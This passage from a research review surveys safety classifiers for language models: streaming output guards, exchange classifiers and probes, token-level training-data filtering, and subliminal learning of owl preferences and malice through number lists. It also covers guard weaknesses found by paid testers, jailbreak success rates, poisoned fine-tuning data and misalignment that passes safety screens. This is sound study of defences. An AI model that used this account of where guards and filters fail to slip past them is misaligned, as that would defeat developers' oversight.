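To test for this, they wrote 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first guard's decisions were:

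| Replies flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The guard seems to have relied mainly on the prompt. Its first flag on a harmful reply typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, and it treated both replies alike in 86% of pairs. It did draw some information from the replies, since it separated 46 pairs, all correctly, and a guard that ignored the replies would have separated none. Lenin and colleagues also take the empty last row as a sign that the guard was judging the prompt, because a guard that read the replies would sometimes get a pair the wrong way round, but this is weaker evidence than the early flags and the pairs treated alike.

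More examples of harmless responses would not have fixed this. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts, the guard's false alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful responses it caught fell by 17 percentage points. It had apparently learned to treat whole topics as safe.

They then created 106,043 new responses in which every safe reply had a harmful counterpart that the same model wrote for the same prompt. About half of the harmful ones began with safe text. They trained a copy of the guard on these responses and averaged its parameters with those of the original. Across six benchmarks, the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false alarms fell by 38%.

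Some of that improvement may be specific to these benchmarks. The researchers based the new responses on the guard's mistakes, including those on the benchmarks, although they excluded the benchmark texts. They also chose the two thresholds on the benchmarks, but this made little difference. When they chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, the score was still 83.3.

A pair test can mislead too. In an early version of the new data, one model had written the safe replies and another the harmful ones. After training on this version, the guard separated 88% of test pairs, but its benchmark score rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned to recognize the two models' styles.

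In an earlier round, the average of the two guards also missed more of the harms that began partway through a response. It caught 47.6% of them, compared with 72.6% for the retrained copy. However, the copy's benchmark score was nearly 5 points lower, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would pick the guard that misses more of these harms.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, found early flags in other guards. They had people mark the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses where the harm was easy to locate, then compared those positions with where the guards intervened. Two guards trained with finer-grained labels, one of them Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming version, tended to intervene before the marked token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to keywords, but the guards could also intervene early because they rely on the prompt or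 because their training labels place the onset of harm before the explicit content.

This is consistent with the Qwen team's 86% figure, because a flag can come several words too early and still fall in the right sentence. The two results also come from different sets of responses.

Fang and colleagues' own guard uses no token labels. It takes a full-response guard, finds internal features that are more active on unsafe examples, and tracks them token by token. The positions where it intervened were distributed more like the onsets marked by humans. But a guard could match that distribution and still stop individual responses in the wrong places, so comparing the positions within each response would be more convincing.

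### The case for sentences

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a token carries too little meaning for a reliable decision, and that waiting for the full response means deciding too late. Their guard judges the text after each sentence. A buffer hides each new sentence until the guard has approved it, and the model writes the next one in the meantime.

In a simulation with chunks of about ten tokens, each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for all 16 checks in an average response would have added 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model kept writing reduced the delay to 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, and to 102.5 milliseconds at 320.

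Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses. Qwen3Guard's streaming version averaged about 70% and 9% on the same measures. But the measure of speed counts sentences from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a guard scores higher by flagging the harmless first sentence than by waiting for the harm, so a guard that judged only the prompt could score very well.

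One of the benchmarks, which Yu and colleagues built themselves, includes safe and unsafe responses to similar requests, and its false alarms partly test whether SentGuard relied on the prompt alone. The false-alarm rate works out at about 5%, so it probably did not, although SentGuard's training data came from the same collection.

On one benchmark, a guard trained on partial responses caught 89% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete responses. This supports training a guard on the kind of unfinished text it will have to classify, but doesn't show that sentences are a better unit than tokens.

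Wei and colleagues make a more direct comparison by training both SentGuard and Qwen3Guard's streaming version on the same datasets. On the three datasets where each guard used its own unit, the token-level guard scored 0.5 to 2.7 points higher, but it also had twice as many parameters, which could explain the gap. These results therefore don't show a clear accuracy advantage for either unit. Sentences do make it easier to hold text back until the guard has checked it.

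### Anticipating what comes next

A streaming guard, which checks a response as it is generated, can wrongly flag text that the rest of the response would show to be safe. For example, a reply that mentions an overdose might go on to explain how to prevent one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check for such cases. When the guard flags a token, another version of the same model summarizes how the response will probably continue, reasons about the whole response, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

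The second check lowered the average rate of unnecessary refusals from 28.7% to 7.2% on four collections of sensitive but harmless requests. Jailbreak attempts succeeded about as often with the check (12.5%) as without it (12.0%).

It is less clear that anticipation was responsible for the improvement. The comparison removed the prediction, the reasoning and the second verdict together, so any careful second check might have helped as much. Model size also mattered. FreoStream uses the smallest Qwen3Guard streaming model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and on its own refused 28.4% of the harmless requests, while the 8-billion-parameter version on its own refused only 11.4%.

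The second check also takes time, during which the model keeps writing. Unless the system holds back the new text, a user could see more of a harmful response before it stops.

### Reading the whole exchange

Sharma and colleagues' original system at Anthropic had two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read only the response and scored it at every token. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content, with a focus on chemical, biological and other weapons. An updated version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of refused requests in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

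A classifier that never sees the prompt can't judge a reply by the prompt alone, but it may also lack context it needs to understand the reply, and attackers can exploit that. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate prompt and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the reply in that context as the model writes it. Paid testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query in the new system, but they found only 13 in the old system and 2 in the new one. If both systems were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about one time in four.

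The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the earlier pair, because a larger model now had to read every response. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first classifier reads everything and passes on about 10% of exchanges. Its false alarms lead to a closer look, not a refusal, so it can afford to be oversensitive. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f reaches the second, then

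average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second, so c₂ = 3c₁. With f = 0.1, the average is 1.3c₁, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. Together with newer models and other improvements, this reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier.

The final version uses probes, which read activations that the protected model has already computed, so they need very little extra compute. A probe screens every exchange, and a probe and a separate classifier together examine the suspicious ones. In a trial that used real traffic without affecting users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

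The probes' training also deals with the problem of copied labels. Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges, but they averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens and gave more weight to the tokens most relevant to the harmful label. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless, even if the exchange later becomes dangerous. Averaging also prevents one unusually high score from triggering a flag, but it probably makes harm confined to a token or two harder to detect. HaloGuard's high threshold is designed to catch such harm.

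An exchange classifier could still learn to judge mainly the prompt, as the first HaloGuard did. How much this matters depends on the guard's purpose. If a developer wants to block nearly all detailed help with weapons, a prompt asking for it is already a good reason to intervene. But a general-purpose guard also has to allow refusals, safety warnings and historical accounts, which a prompt-based judgement misclassifies.

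### Sycophancy and deception

All of these guards target harmful content, which overlaps only partly with the five failures. Qwen3Guard's policy includes insults and hate speech, but HaloGuard counts a rude reply as safe if it gives no harmful help. Qwen3Guard also covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events and public figures, but it has no category for telling users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues say developers could write rules for misaligned behaviour, but their tests concern weapons. Good results on harmful content are therefore not evidence that these guards would catch sycophancy or deception.

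For sycophancy, the closest evidence comes from judges that read a finished exchange. Huang and colleagues' judge usually agreed with people about whether a response endorsed the user's framing. A similar judge could screen responses before users see them, but we can't tell from that agreement how many good responses it would block. To catch a model giving in to the user on a factual question, a classifier would also need to know whether the user was right.

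The Qwen team's method of sampling continuations could also produce training labels for a guard against deception, since Merrill and Srivastava found deceptive commitment points in nearly the same way, but their classifiers were too weak to serve as an alarm. Where a lie and an honest denial use the same words, a guard would need probes as well as the text, whether it judges particular words or whole responses. Cunningham and colleagues' system shows that running probes on every exchange can take little compute. Training probes to recognize kinds of lie that were not in their training data is harder.

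Even with a perfect detector, the system would have to handle some of these failures differently. Cutting off dangerous instructions prevents at least part of the harm, but if an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, the system has to add the missing warning.

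## Classifiers that filter training data

Guards act after a model has learned to write harmful text. Developers can also act earlier, by removing text from the model's training data. To do this well, they need to know whether a word, a passage or the whole document teaches the unwanted behaviour.

### Word lists and document classifiers

The simplest filter discards any document that contains a word on a list. The developers of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, used a list originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) grouped 100,000 of the discarded documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

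The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier identified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it identified as White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets and may have treated some of the listed words as signs of dialect, which could explain part of the gap. Word lists also miss implicitly toxic text.

Classifiers avoid some of these mistakes, but filters with the same purpose can remove very different amounts of text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web text that names real people. The C4 word list removed 2.3% of the sentences naming Western men and 4.2% of those naming Western women. Perspective, the toxicity classifier, removed 0.11% and 0.13% respectively. Filters that keep only documents resembling Wikipedia or popular web pages removed far more, and they removed more sentences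 about men than about women.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document about farming may contain two sentences on treating an infection. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering individual tokens works better. They wanted to keep models from learning dangerous subjects, but the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. So they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it without damaging its knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

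Medical text was scattered widely through the training data, a collection of educational web pages. A token classifier detected medical tokens in about 77% of the documents, and in 37% of the documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, so at least 19% passed even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

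Rathi and Radford removed tokens in two ways. A language model normally learns by adjusting its parameters to make each token of the training text more probable. In loss masking, the flagged tokens no longer count:

loss = −Σ m_t × log P(y_t | y_<t)

Here m_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context for later ones. In "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home", it would learn to predict "and went home" after reading about the catheter, but not to predict the catheter. The second method, removal, also replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. This makes the context less coherent, but it prevents the model from learning about the catheter indirectly.

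To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, as measured by loss, token filtering consistently did less damage to their predictions of biology text.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

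slowdown = compute used with filtering / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The slowdown grew with model size, and for the largest model it was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Since compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an estimated 22-million-parameter unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model about as well as a 330-million-parameter one. Because 22 million is below the smallest size in the series, the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line, which makes it less certain than the 30-fold figure.

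The loss of knowledge also showed in the filtered models' answers, which scored close to chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The filtered models' scores on other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

Someone who has a model's weights could try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on medical text. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as many.

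A filtered model might be harder to control on the subject filtered out of its training data. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates.

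Earlier studies of toxicity had found the opposite, that models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell an unfamiliar subject from familiar ones, but that toxic text is harder to distinguish because it mostly combines words the model has seen elsewhere. This is an early sign that filtering may work differently for topics than for behaviours.

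### How the tokens got their labels

People can label documents fairly easily, but labelling millions of tokens by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder built for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. One language model described each feature, and another classified each description as medical or not. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

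A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average on it. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. This second rule is meant to catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines a language model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because the words after "virus" can determine whether it is a medical word. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 against the original labels, which contain mistakes.

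When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and copied the label to every token, the resulting filters were only slightly worse than with token-level labels, though the gap grew with model size. Copied labels do less harm in data filtering than in streaming guards, because a data filter that wrongly flags a token loses only that token. Random errors did more damage, and even a small increase in them made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more tokens, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

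### A topic and a disposition

The classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, which are not always the tokens a model learns medicine from. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that it may miss some influential tokens because they contain no medical knowledge. Their results suggest that, for medicine, the two sets of tokens overlap enough for filtering to work.

They expect their findings to extend to filtering for alignment, but did not test this. It is plausible when the unwanted material is about a particular topic, such as documents that explain how developers monitor a model's reasoning. But sycophancy is not tied to a topic, since people give in to each other in texts about tax, cooking and religion, and the same texts contain honest agreement in similar words.

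Filtering tokens is not always better than filtering whole documents. A token filter could mask the error in some examples, such as the "5" in a reply that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5, if its classifier could do the subtraction. But if the fault is something the answer leaves out, there is no token to mask. A document filter that detected the omission could discard the whole answer.

### Traits in lists of numbers

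Some training data can pass on a trait without containing anything that a reader would object to. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiments work. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A format check discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

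*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a preference for owls and with a teacher model told to be malicious. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning owls rose from 1% to 31% on average, though results varied widely between training runs. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 30%. A Llama model also picked up the preference for owls, but hardly any of the malicious behaviour.

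To find the signal in the numbers, Liu and colleagues measured a preference gap:

gap = log P(list | instruction with the trait) − average log P(list | neutral instructions)

The gap is a sum over tokens. If a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.2 when told to love owls and 0.1 otherwise, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69. A comma that is almost certain under any instruction adds almost nothing.

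Liu and colleagues found that the five tokens with the largest gaps in each list, positive or negative, made up on average 71% of the total size of the gaps for the malicious teacher and 67% for the owl-loving one. The lists were about 39 tokens long, so five tokens are about 13% of a list. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the five largest would make up only about 31% of the total. Predictable commas and spaces probably account for some of the concentration.

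The signal can therefore be concentrated in a few positions even when it can't be seen in the words themselves. The same five tokens could appear in a harmless list of numbers. They stand out only when someone compares the probabilities that a particular model gives them under two instructions, and neither a word-count baseline nor a careful reader has those probabilities.

An earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues supports the idea that tokens with a large gap teach students the trait, although a large gap does not prove that a particular token does. They looked for positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Students trained only on those positions still acquired the trait, and masking the positions weakened the effect. So loss masking can work here too, but only if the developer knows which preferences to compare and has a model to compare them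 with.

Liu and colleagues also sorted lists by their gap, averaged per token, and trained a separate Qwen student on each sixth of the data:

| Lists used for training | Answers mentioning owls | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gaps | 15.7% | 36.4% |
| Second sixth | 16.3% | 41.4% |
| Third sixth | 0.8% | 32.7% |
| Fourth sixth | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| Fifth sixth | 0.1% | 15.6% |
| Smallest gaps | 0.1% | 0.0% |

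Discarding the top third of the lists would probably have been enough for owls, but a developer would have had to discard nearly everything for the malicious teacher. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The lists in the owl column came from a teacher told to love cats, so knowing what a teacher was told doesn't reveal every preference that a selection of its output can pass on.

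The effect mostly disappeared when the student was a different model from the teacher. A Qwen student trained on lists from the malicious Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, but Llama and Gemma students did so less than 1% of the time, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen the lists with the largest gaps for each student.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is also a product of the training method. Most of these experiments, including those of Liu and colleagues, use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the standard instructions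 used in its training, but in 13% without them, close to the 9% before training. Subliminal learning may therefore be a smaller practical danger than the first results suggested. However, Cloud and colleagues also found it in models they trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public.

### What a filter can learn from one document

Let D be the training data and B the rate of some unwanted behaviour. The effect of a document d is then

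effect of d = B(after training on D) − B(after training on D without d)

A filter that reads one document at a time has to estimate what a model would learn from the document alone. It can detect that a document contains a slur or explains a medical procedure, and for medicine that was enough to predict much of what a model would learn. It was not enough for the number lists, because the same list could pass on a trait or have no effect, depending on the student model and the training method.

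Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a harmful effect in another, depending on the rest of the data. They used small models and datasets they had constructed, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data which passes a safety screen can still make a small research model misaligned. Such screens are one of several defences that developers use.

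Even a filter with access to the student may struggle to judge single documents. Liu and colleagues found that a list's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that list moved the student towards the trait. When they divided the lists into ten groups by gap, the groups' average gaps correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with the movement after 200 steps. A higher correlation is expected because averaging over hundreds of lists removes noise, but it also means that a developer could identify a harmful group without being able to tell which lists in it were responsible.

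An alternative is to monitor the student model instead of the data. Every five training steps, Liu and colleagues checked the probabilities the student assigned to a fixed set of answers, and penalized it if they moved too far towards or away from the trait. In the Qwen model, this reduced owl answers from 31% to 2% and misaligned answers from 30% to 6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In the Llama model, owl answers fell from 18% to 1%, but accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. Developers don't need to find the responsible tokens to use this method, but they must know which trait to look for.
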